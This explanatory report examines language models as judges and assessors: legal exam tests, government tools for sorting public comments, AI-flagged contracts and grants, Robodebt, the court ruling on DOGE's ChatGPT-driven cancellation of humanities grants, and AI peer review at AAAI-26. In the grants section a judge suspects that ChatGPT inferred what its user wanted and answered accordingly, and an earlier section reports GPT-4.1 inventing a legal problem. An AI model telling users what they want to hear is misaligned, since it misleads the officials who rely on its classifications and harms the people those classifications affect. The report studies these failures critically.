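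Running GPT-4o a hundred times is more like asking one person the same question a hundred times than asking a hundred independent judges. Yet when Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment with the same settings and random seeds, which are meant to reproduce the same output, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

### An exam for Polish adjudicators

Both experiments mainly tested a choice between two outcomes, which is easier than writing a full judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates, plus a searchable database of statutes and past rulings that the humans did not have. The official examiners marked the written judgments. GPT-4o also marked them, using the examiners'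 criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Model | Examiners' mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, and serious errors would have disqualified all three judgments regardless of their scores. The examiners gave every model zero for its use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each one 28 out of 30. GPT-4o also barely distinguished Bielik's judgment, which the examiners found unintelligible, from the other two.

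GPT-4.1's judgment was the most misleading. It looked like a real ruling and at first seemed legally sound even to the examiners, but on closer reading they found that it had invented a legal problem. The same model was very accurate on formal details such as filing dates and fees, getting them right roughly 98% of the time on about 100 test cases. That would make it useful for a first check of whether an appeal is admissible, even though it could not decide the appeal.

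These marks are poor evidence about current models. GPT-4.1 was also one of the two worst performers in the car accident experiment, but GPT-5, released months later, made no mistakes in that experiment. And the exam tested each model on a single written case.

Newer tests suggest that models have improved but still have trouble with judges' work. *Magis-Bench* (May 2026) uses 74 questions from recent Brazilian exams for judges. The best of 23 models scored less than 70% of the maximum, though this test too predates the latest models. Four models graded the answers, and their rankings of the 23 were almost identical (0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). That agreement is only limited evidence that the marks are right, since graders can make the same mistakes.

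*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, compared three model graders with three human annotators. The graders agreed with one another far more than the humans did on how comprehensive an answer was, but each grader's scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The graders all ranked the three model setups in the same order, so they may be more useful for comparing systems than for scoring a single judgment.

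Exam questions also leave out much of the difficulty of a real dispute. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, found that most strong models did better on judicial exam questions than on legal consultations, where they had to work out what the person wanted and organise the facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that standard legal benchmarks use questions in which the lawyer's work of sorting out the problem has already been done. Courts receive much messier material from people who don't have lawyers.

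### Why past rulings are a weak yardstick

An alternative to exams is to check whether a model predicts what courts decided. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 studies of language models in law. Nearly all of those on predicting judgments had the model choose from fixed labels, typically two, such as guilty and not guilty. Few studies let the model answer that a case was unclear.

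Scoring a model by how often it matches judges' rulings works well enough when any competent judge would reach the same result. But suppose judges split 60–40 on some type of case, and each case goes to one judge at random. A model that always gives the majority's answer will match 60% of the rulings, while a second judge from the same court will match only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The model therefore scores higher than a real judge without weighing anything, and a court that adopted it would lose the minority view entirely.

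Following the law can also lower a model's score. In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 always gave the legally expected answer, but the judges gave it only 52% of the time, so GPT-5 would have matched 52% of their rulings. In the war crimes appeal, a program that upheld every conviction without reading the file would have matched about 74% of the judges' decisions.

A correct prediction also does not show that the reasoning was sound. In the human rights study, the quality of a model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction matched the court's ruling.

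Asking experts for the right answer instead does not remove the problem, because they disagree too. Kelsall and colleagues describe a study in which experienced lawyers looked for conflicts between clauses in contracts. They identified 43 conflicts, but only two of the lawyers gave similar answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models disagreed much less than people on the legal questions it tested, even across different model families and prompts. Rizner nevertheless argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that a court choosing a model is in effect choosing among competing philosophies of contract law, and recommends checking high-stakes advice against several systems.

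A better test would give each case to several judges and record how they split. If the judges all agree, a model that reaches a different result is probably wrong. If they are divided, matching one judge's ruling proves little, and a useful model would show that the case is close and give the best argument for each side.

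## Which government assessments do models now make?

Governments have published the most about models that sort public comments on proposed rules. They have published much less about tools that flag regulations, contracts and grants for cancellation, or that search for people whose visas could be revoked, though mistakes by these tools can do a person more harm. The table gives one example of each kind.

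| What the software judges | Example | What it does | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments | Consult (UK) | Sorts responses into themes, which officials can change | Several evaluations, mostly by the team that built it |
| Existing regulations | Spreadsheets at the US housing department, probably made with AI | Recommends clauses to remove | None known |
| Contracts | A contract tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs | Flags contracts to cancel | Journalists found it misvalued over a thousand |
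| Grants | ChatGPT, on US humanities grants | Labels grants that officials may cancel | No test by the agency known |
| Visas | "Catch and Revoke" at the US State Department | Searches social media posts | None known |
| Benefits | Robodebt (Australia), a formula and not a model | Decided that people owed money | Created debts that did not exist |

### Public comments on proposed rules

In the United States, Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which fills them in through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment on it, and the agency considers the comments before issuing the final rule. Courts have read the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs this process, as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments. The number of comments for or against a rule does not decide the outcome, and one comment that exposes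 a flaw in the agency's evidence can count for more than 10,000 copies of a form letter.

Agencies sometimes change rules in response to comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies since 2016. Agencies took wording directly from 11% of the comments on provisions they later changed, and from 26% of the comments that matched newly added provisions. These percentages rely on a language model's classifications. They also exclude provisions that stayed the same, so a typical comment is much less likely to succeed.

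At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to sort comments by hand, photocopying them, cutting them up and grouping the pieces by category.

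The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began building a generative AI tool in July 2023, the month it proposed an amendment to its foreign quarantine rules. The tool judges whether each public comment supports the proposal, opposes it or is neutral. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported that the agency was using it by August 2026. The health department's public entry on the tool, *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, lists documentation of the training and evaluation data as missing.

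A second CDC tool groups similar comments. HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review* states that staff still review every comment by hand afterwards, so officially the model only assists. Another part of HHS had a tool that did more, which it retired in February 2024. The tool tagged each comment's topic, sentiment and intent, and also wrote first drafts of the summaries, according to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*.

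Models are better at judging whether a comment supports a policy proposal than at identifying its main argument. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. On whether a comment supported the proposal, the models agreed with the researchers' own labels 91–96% of the time. But when each model described the main argument in its own words, all four gave the same argument for only 1.4% of the comments, and for 78% they gave three or four different ones. When the models chose from 17 categories written by experts, all four agreed on 30% of the comments, but individual models matched the human labeller's choice only 41–70% of the time.

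In one comment, a convenience store worker warned that perishable food would spoil if stores had to keep a set number of units on display. One model labelled the comment as inventory waste, and the other three labelled it as a burden or impact on small businesses. All of these labels are reasonable, but an official who saw only "small business impact" in a table of results would not learn about the warning about spoiled food.

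### The UK's consultation tool

Consult has more published testing than any other comment tool described here. The Incubator for AI, a UK government team, built it for the roughly 600 public consultations the government runs each year. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool, describes how it worked in May 2025, when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model added background to each consultation question and classified each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then extracted themes from batches of answers, merged duplicates and reworded the list in neutral terms, and officials could edit the result. Finally, the model assigned each answer to any number of themes, or to none.

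The evaluations compare Consult's themes for each answer with a human reviewer's. They use the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepts) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reviewer assigns themes A and C and Consult assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The table shows average scores.

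| Consultation | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scottish Government) | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water industry (Independent Water Commission) | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits (Department for Work and Pensions) | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Scottish score comes from the first live trial, described by Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) in *Consult Evaluation*. The benefits scores come from the largest of the three, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which 125 people checked 87,738 answers. The water scores appear in the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

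Consult sorted more than 50,000 answers about the water industry in around two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. In the other two evaluations, the median check took 19 seconds and 23 seconds respectively. At that pace, the experts could check about 4,000 answers in 22 hours, so they probably checked only a sample. The team also reviewed responses from "stakeholders" by hand. If that means organisations, their responses were probably read more closely than those from members of the public.

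The government says that Consult is at least as accurate as people, but the comparison favours the tool. In the benefits evaluation, both reviewers started from Consult's suggestions and edited them. If each reviewer independently leaves 80% of the suggestions unchanged, Consult matches each reviewer 80% of the time. Both reviewers leave the same suggestion unchanged about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and otherwise they match only when they make the same edit. Consult can therefore agree with the reviewers more often than they agree with each other without being any better at the task.

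The two benefits scores also come from different rounds of checking, and officials gave more feedback on the themes between rounds. That can change the score considerably. For answers submitted through an organised campaign, which the team evaluated separately, Consult's score against reviewers rose from about 0.44 in the first round to 0.86 in the second.

An earlier test avoided the first problem by having people label the answers themselves. Consult chose the same themes as a senior policy adviser 62% of the time, while two other advisers did so 70–73% of the time, according to DSIT. The test used an older version of Consult, and newer models may well do better. As of September 2026, the team was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider release in 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

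### How an unusual comment disappears

An average score mostly reflects common themes, because they make up most of the data. In the Scottish trial, both Consult and the reviewers could label an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that was not on the list. Consult did this 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", Consult had wrongly labelled the answer "No Reason Given", and the reviewer removed that label.

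Some of the 793 labels were reviewers' mistakes or a way to mark negative answers. Makinson and colleagues also report that a longer draft list of themes had covered most of the missing ones, which were lost when Consult and the officials shortened the list. A longer list would help, but it would take officials longer to check, and the Scottish reviewers already found that step exhausting.

In the benefits evaluation, reviewers marked 4.5% of answers (about 3,200) "None of the above", an option Consult didn't have. The Incubator for AI takes the low percentage as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, which seems fair. But its test of whether Consult ranked the themes correctly left out any theme found in fewer than 5% of answers. For a question with 5,000 answers, a point that 249 people made would not count. Leaving out rare themes is sensible when the aim is to find out what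 most respondents think, but it makes the test a poor one for American rulemaking, where the agency may have to answer a point that only one person raised.

Judging relevance carries a similar risk, because an answer the model labels irrelevant may get no further attention. In the earlier test, Consult agreed with the senior adviser on relevance about 95% of the time and tended to keep doubtful answers, which is the safer mistake. In Scotland, it tended to exclude them instead, using "No Reason Given" 1.5 times as often as the reviewers did.

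Summaries can lose minority views even when the sorting is good. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise 3,000 people's opinions on ten public questions and found that the summaries consistently under-represented minority positions. A specially trained model scored the summaries, but its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48).

In a consultation on its AI strategy, the Canadian government used four models to identify themes in 64,600 responses and also applied AI to 32 expert reports. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist compared the published summary with the expert reports. He found that the experts disagreed about how quickly and how broadly to regulate AI, while the summary presented trust as a settled goal. He could check this only because the government had published the reports, but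 it had not published the public's responses. It is unclear whether the models left out the disagreement or officials did so when editing the output. Geist also used chatbots to summarise the reports, so AI may have affected his comparison too.

One remedy is to have people read the comments on which models disagree, as Najera and colleagues propose. For 266 of the 1,260 comments on food shops, models using the expert categories either split three or four ways or disagreed about support, so people would need to read only about a fifth of the comments. This review would still miss any comment that every model puts in the same wrong category.

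Agencies could also let a model draft their replies to comments. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking, treats this still more as a possibility than a documented practice. The legal risk would be greater than with sorting comments. An agency has to show that it reasoned its way to the final rule, and its replies are part of the evidence. If one model groups the comments and another answers the groups, the agency may claim to have considered an objection that nobody there has read.

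The Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini draft rules. Skerry quotes its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan: "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." The department also uses AI agents to categorise comments. Commenters use AI too. An air pollution authority in Southern California rejected a proposed rule on gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The Consultation Institute, a British body, warns that using AI to analyse AI-written responses could distort public opinion twice without anyone noticing.

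### Regulations, contracts, grants and visas

In 2025, staff at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development received spreadsheets in which "the system" had picked out clauses of housing regulations for complete or partial removal, according to emails detailed in Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. The group, which investigates the Trump administration, infers that the system used AI. This is likely, since WIRED had reported that a student working for DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, used AI to flag the department's rules for "overreach". But outsiders can't check how accurately the system analyzed the regulations, because the department withheld more than 100 documents on the subject, giving reasons such as "draft of AI prompt". Agencies normally have to give notice and invite public comment before repealing a rule, just as they do before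 making one, so one model could recommend a repeal and another could sort the objections to it.

The contract tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs is the clearest documented failure among these American examples. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. It had valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. Anyone who compared the model's figure with the contract would have caught this nearly thousandfold error. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), an advocacy group's collection of press reports, adds that the flagged contracts included one for a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments.

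The best-documented case involving grants is DOGE's use of ChatGPT to label humanities grants that officials then cancelled. The budget office may want a broader tool. Its director, Russell Vought, did not deny an interest when asked in Congress about a tool to flag grants that don't fit the president's agenda. Research funders have separately begun to try models on new grant applications.

The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme uses AI to search foreigners' social media posts, with the stated aim of finding supporters of terrorism and antisemitism. Freedom House, a group that monitors civil liberties, says the programme covers 33 million people. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, about 33,000 people would be affected. Such errors can be crude. NBC News reported in 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a smaller AI screening tool to find recruits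 with police experience, who needed less training. The tool also selected people with no such experience because their CVs contained the word "officer".

### What the federal inventory counts

US agencies must publish a list of their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 entries from 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 105% more than in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the increase at 69% because it uses a higher total for 2024. Late entries to the 2024 list probably explain the difference. FedScoop reports that most of the uses were still in pilots or earlier stages.

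Agencies rated 445 of the uses as high-impact, the category that requires minimum safeguards. Another 110 were presumed high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). The health department rated its comment tools as affecting neither rights nor safety.

The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also omits many everyday uses of commercial software. Under the White House budget office (OMB)'s *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies only have to certify that such uses exist, unless they are high-impact. If an official pastes comments into a general chatbot, that use might therefore never be listed. The number of entries is also a poor measure of the number of judgments, because one entry can cover a pilot with ten cases or a system that screens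 millions of people. The entries for the comment tools don't include the number of comments processed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, the best-known failure of automated government assessment, did not use an AI model. From 2015 to 2019, it compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the software typically divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the average as the person's real income in each one. Recipients who could not disprove that figure, which often required payslips from years earlier, received a demand for money.

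In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A woman earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she has no income. She correctly receives A$500 each time. Her tax record shows A$15,600 for the year (13 × 1,200), which the software averages to A$600 a fortnight. On that income, she would have been entitled to only A$250 (500 − 0.5 × (600 − 100)). The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$3,250, when she owes nothing.

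The average is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people who need unemployment benefits for part of a year usually don't. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the scheme had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

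The software calculated correctly but used an annual average to answer a question about particular fortnights, so testing whether it followed its instructions would not have revealed the fault. An agency can make the same kind of mistake with a language model, however accurate, if it uses a comment's category in place of its argument, or a person's job title in place of their experience.

Robodebt also shows how a tool's role can change. Before the scheme, staff used mismatches between the records to choose which cases to investigate. Under Robodebt, the government dropped most of the investigation and made recipients prove that they owed nothing, so the mismatches were now used to decide cases, not just to select them. An agency that stops checking a model's recommendations makes the same change, even if the software stays the same.

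Other lessons from Robodebt don't apply as well to language models. Robodebt's formula made the same mistake for everyone, and anyone with payslips and a calculator could show what it was. When the government conceded in a 2019 court case that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, every debt based on it alone was in doubt. A language model has no such formula to check, and it may misread one file but read the next correctly, so one successful appeal reveals much less about other cases. But a model can read payslips and employers' letters, which the formula ignored. This could have prevented many of the false debts, but only if the agency had collected the documents before it demanded the money.

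## What happened when ChatGPT was used to pick humanities grants for cancellation?

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Two men from the cost-cutting team DOGE chose the grants, relying on one-sentence answers from ChatGPT for many of them. Unlike Australia's welfare agency, the NEH already had the documents it needed, which were the grant applications, but the two men never opened them.

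In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Her 143-page decision of 7 May declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds.

### How the agency normally reviews grants

An application to NEH normally goes to a panel of expert reviewers, then to the agency's staff, and then to the National Council on the Humanities, which includes 26 private citizens chosen for their knowledge of the field. The agency's chair then makes the final decision. Chairs have followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time.

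NEH had almost never canceled a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations. The examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

| | Normal review of an application | DOGE's review in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Expert panels, staff, the council and the chair | Two DOGE staff with no experience of grants or humanities research |
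| What they read | The application | A short description, the amount and the money left to pay |
| What they asked | Whether the project served the purposes Congress set | Mainly whether it related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and whether the Biden administration had awarded it |

### From a spreadsheet to a cancellation letter

In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A".

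Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to overrule the agency's staff, who knew the grants best, and find more to cancel among those they had marked "N/A".

Fox gave ChatGPT each short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* also quotes an instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

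The words "at all" in the prompt set a very low threshold. Most humanities projects have some link to culture, identity or a wider audience, and 120 characters leave little room to say whether that link is central or trivial. ChatGPT classified a Boston Symphony Orchestra project to digitise recordings of its Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 as DEI because it would share "valuable cultural heritage". It also classified a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes as DEI, explaining that the industry had influenced officials "to favor plastics" and adding the tag "#DEI". As quoted in the ruling, this answer is about 175 characters long and contains the words "this description", so it apparently broke the prompt's rules on length and wording.

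McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox wanted and answered accordingly. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone may explain most of the answers, and the model sometimes answered no. Checking a sample of answers against the full applications would have shown how bad the classifications were. The judge found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh meaningfully reviewed any of them.

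Fox copied the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's ratings, and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he replied that DOGE should spare any project whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

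One version of the letter said the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and neither did the 27 documents that the government first gave the court as its complete record of the decision. After McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest, it produced about 3,700 more documents, including the ones that revealed the use of ChatGPT. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, filed some of them with its request for judgment on 6 March 2026, according to ACLS (2026).

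It is less clear how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT's answers. DOGE's final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 of the Biden administration's grants were kept. The government marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI and cancelled the others because they dated from the Biden years. Cavanaugh testified that no DEI grant could go on the list to keep, so a "yes" from ChatGPT ruled a grant out. Few grants that got a "no" were kept.

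Because about 97% of the grants were cancelled, the model probably changed few outcomes. It mostly supplied reasons, much as the Quebec arbitrator said his legal AI tool had done. The case is weak evidence about how well a model selects grants, but it shows how easily an agency can get a written reason for something it already wants to do.

### No legal authority

McMahon's first ground is about who made the decision. Congress authorized the NEH's chair, advised by the council, to award the agency's grants, and gave DOGE no power over them. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

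McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not accept this, because he had written otherwise in an email and could not explain why some grants had been kept while similar ones were cancelled. She held that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*). The result would have been the same if Fox had carefully read every application himself instead of using ChatGPT.

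### Viewpoint discrimination

The second ground is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government may promote its own message and does not have to subsidise every opinion. But when it pays private people to express their own ideas, it may not take the money away because it dislikes their viewpoint. McMahon found that NEH grants pay for private expression. Grantees own their work, and the agency's terms require them to state that their views are not necessarily the agency's.

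The government relied on Supreme Court decisions that allow it to fund some activities and not others. McMahon replied that Congress had set the limits in those cases. Here, Congress had told NEH to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, among others, so DOGE was penalising some of the subjects that the law encouraged.

The viewpoint-discrimination ground does not depend on whether ChatGPT classified a grant correctly. DOGE cancelled the orchestra's grant because it believed the project expressed a disfavoured view, and punishing someone for a view they don't hold is still viewpoint discrimination. A perfectly accurate model would have spared the orchestra, but cancelling the grants that did concern DEI would still have been a violation.

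McMahon also held that cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them was discrimination based on political association. This holding covers the grants that nobody had marked as DEI.

### Equal protection

The third ground comes from the Fifth Amendment, which courts read as barring the federal government from treating people unequally because of characteristics such as race. A racial classification is lawful only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test for classifications by sex is somewhat easier to meet.

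McMahon pointed to Fox's search terms and to hundreds of ChatGPT explanations in which the only reason for a "yes" was race, sex or another protected characteristic. One concerned a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black citizens in Louisiana in 1873. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT's label because the film was "focused on a singular race".

Two projects for discussions about war come close to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT classified one, about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, as DEI. It classified the other, which brought together veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas, as not DEI, on the grounds that the project "focuses on veterans". The descriptions differed in other ways, but ChatGPT's explanation for the first project specifically mentioned Chinese American veterans.

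This ground may be the most open to challenge. DOGE sorted projects by the people they were about, not by the race of the grantees. A white historian writing about the Colfax massacre could have lost a grant in the same way. The government denied using protected characteristics to classify the grants at all, but McMahon found that the evidence blatantly contradicted this. However, she wrote little about the difference between a project's subject and a grantee's race, and a higher court might want to address it more fully.

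### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. It said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the relevant context in the descriptions, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She added that lawyers who file invented citations could also blame ChatGPT, but courts punish them anyway.

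McMahon concluded that when the government adopts a model's classifications in an official action, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She reasoned that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, decided that a connection to DEI would count against a grant, and then adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation, and under oath he defended several of the classifications. He also said that he had done nothing to make sure the way ChatGPT interpreted DEI would not discriminate by race.

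The alternative would be hard to defend, because an agency could escape constitutional limits by having software do what its officials may not. But this case was easy because Fox had pasted the model's words into the lists, which left little doubt that he had adopted them. If an official looks at a model's ranking and then writes separate reasons, it will be harder to prove that the ranking determined the outcome.

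The plaintiffs were also lucky that Fox asked ChatGPT for explanations. If he had asked only for a score from 1 to 10, DOGE could have cancelled the same grants without leaving hundreds of sentences that named race or sex as the reason. His search terms would still have been evidence, but without an explicit classification, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that a neutral-looking process had a discriminatory purpose, which is usually much harder.

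### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling does not address whether a short answer to a vague question is an adequate basis for a government decision. The plaintiffs also raised this issue in claiming that the mass cancellation was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, but McMahon left that claim undecided. The plaintiffs had already won on other grounds, and emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants.

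So agencies may still use models to review grants. For example, NEH's chair could use a tested model to check whether grantees had filed the reports that the law requires. If the model applied a written definition of a complete report and staff confirmed each result, none of the three grounds would obviously apply. But testing and definitions would not make it lawful to use a model to find disfavoured opinions, however well it did so.

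New applications are a harder case, because McMahon accepts that a new administration may prefer to fund different kinds of scholarship, as long as it follows the NEH statute and the Constitution. She does not say how precisely an agency must define that preference before a model applies it, or how many mistakes the model may make.

The ruling requires the government to withdraw the cancellation letters, notify everyone affected, and not use the cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. It does not require immediate payment, and grantees who want to enforce payment may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for money against the government. In August 2026, a federal appeals court made a similar distinction in a different case, ruling against a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but saying that courts cannot force agencies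 to pay them out, according to Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*.

Even full payment would come too late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, says that NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write a book with her $60,000 grant. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before her leave was due to start.

After the May ruling, the White House complained of "liberal judges" but did not say whether it would appeal, according to Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed*. In August 2025, the American Council of Learned Societies had appealed McMahon's earlier decision to dismiss part of the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The dismissed claims concerned the wider dismantling of NEH, including closed programmes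 and staff cuts. Because McMahon is a trial judge, other judges may adopt her rule about ChatGPT's answers but don't have to.

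## How widely do models review scientific papers, and how good are the reviews?

In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few researchers in the field to read a paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and advise whether to publish it. Models now write many of these reviews, although very few journals or conferences officially use models for this. The better models find many real flaws but are less reliable at judging how good or important a paper is.

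### More papers than people can review

Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive whose volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not review them in depth. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. Two years later they had almost doubled again, to 40,363, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap while the archive improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A cap on each author does not prevent growth that comes from more people submitting papers.

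STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. For 2027 its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, and the public list of submissions shows 1,665. In explaining the new rules, STOC argues that authors can now use AI to make progress on an important open problem without understanding the problem or the field.

STOC limits each author to five papers, names the authors, makes submissions public, and requires a 20–30 minute video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. Authors and reviewers may both use LLMs if they disclose it. Because the papers are public, a reviewer who gives one to a chatbot does not breach confidentiality, though the call for papers still requires the authors' consent.

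### The AAAI-26 pilot

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them. It also ran the first large trial of official AI reviews, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote all of these reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the computing credits.

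The system worked in stages:

1. Software converted each PDF into text, because the model often misread equations and tables in the PDF alone. The model received both versions.
2. The model examined the paper five times, looking at its story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related published work.
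3. It combined its findings into a draft review.
4. It compared the draft with the paper, looked for unsupported claims, and revised it.
5. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as missing sections or revealed author names, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. In the first phase, it appeared beside at least two human reviews, and senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers should advance. Authors could respond to it only if their paper advanced, so a mistaken criticism could contribute to a first-phase rejection before they could correct it. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

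### What the survey found

The survey used a voluntary questionnaire attached to individual reviews and collected 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues do not give a response rate, but the 575 questionnaires that authors returned about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers, and the 1,434 from committee members represent at most about 5% of the committee.

Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more often and made more technical errors. Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

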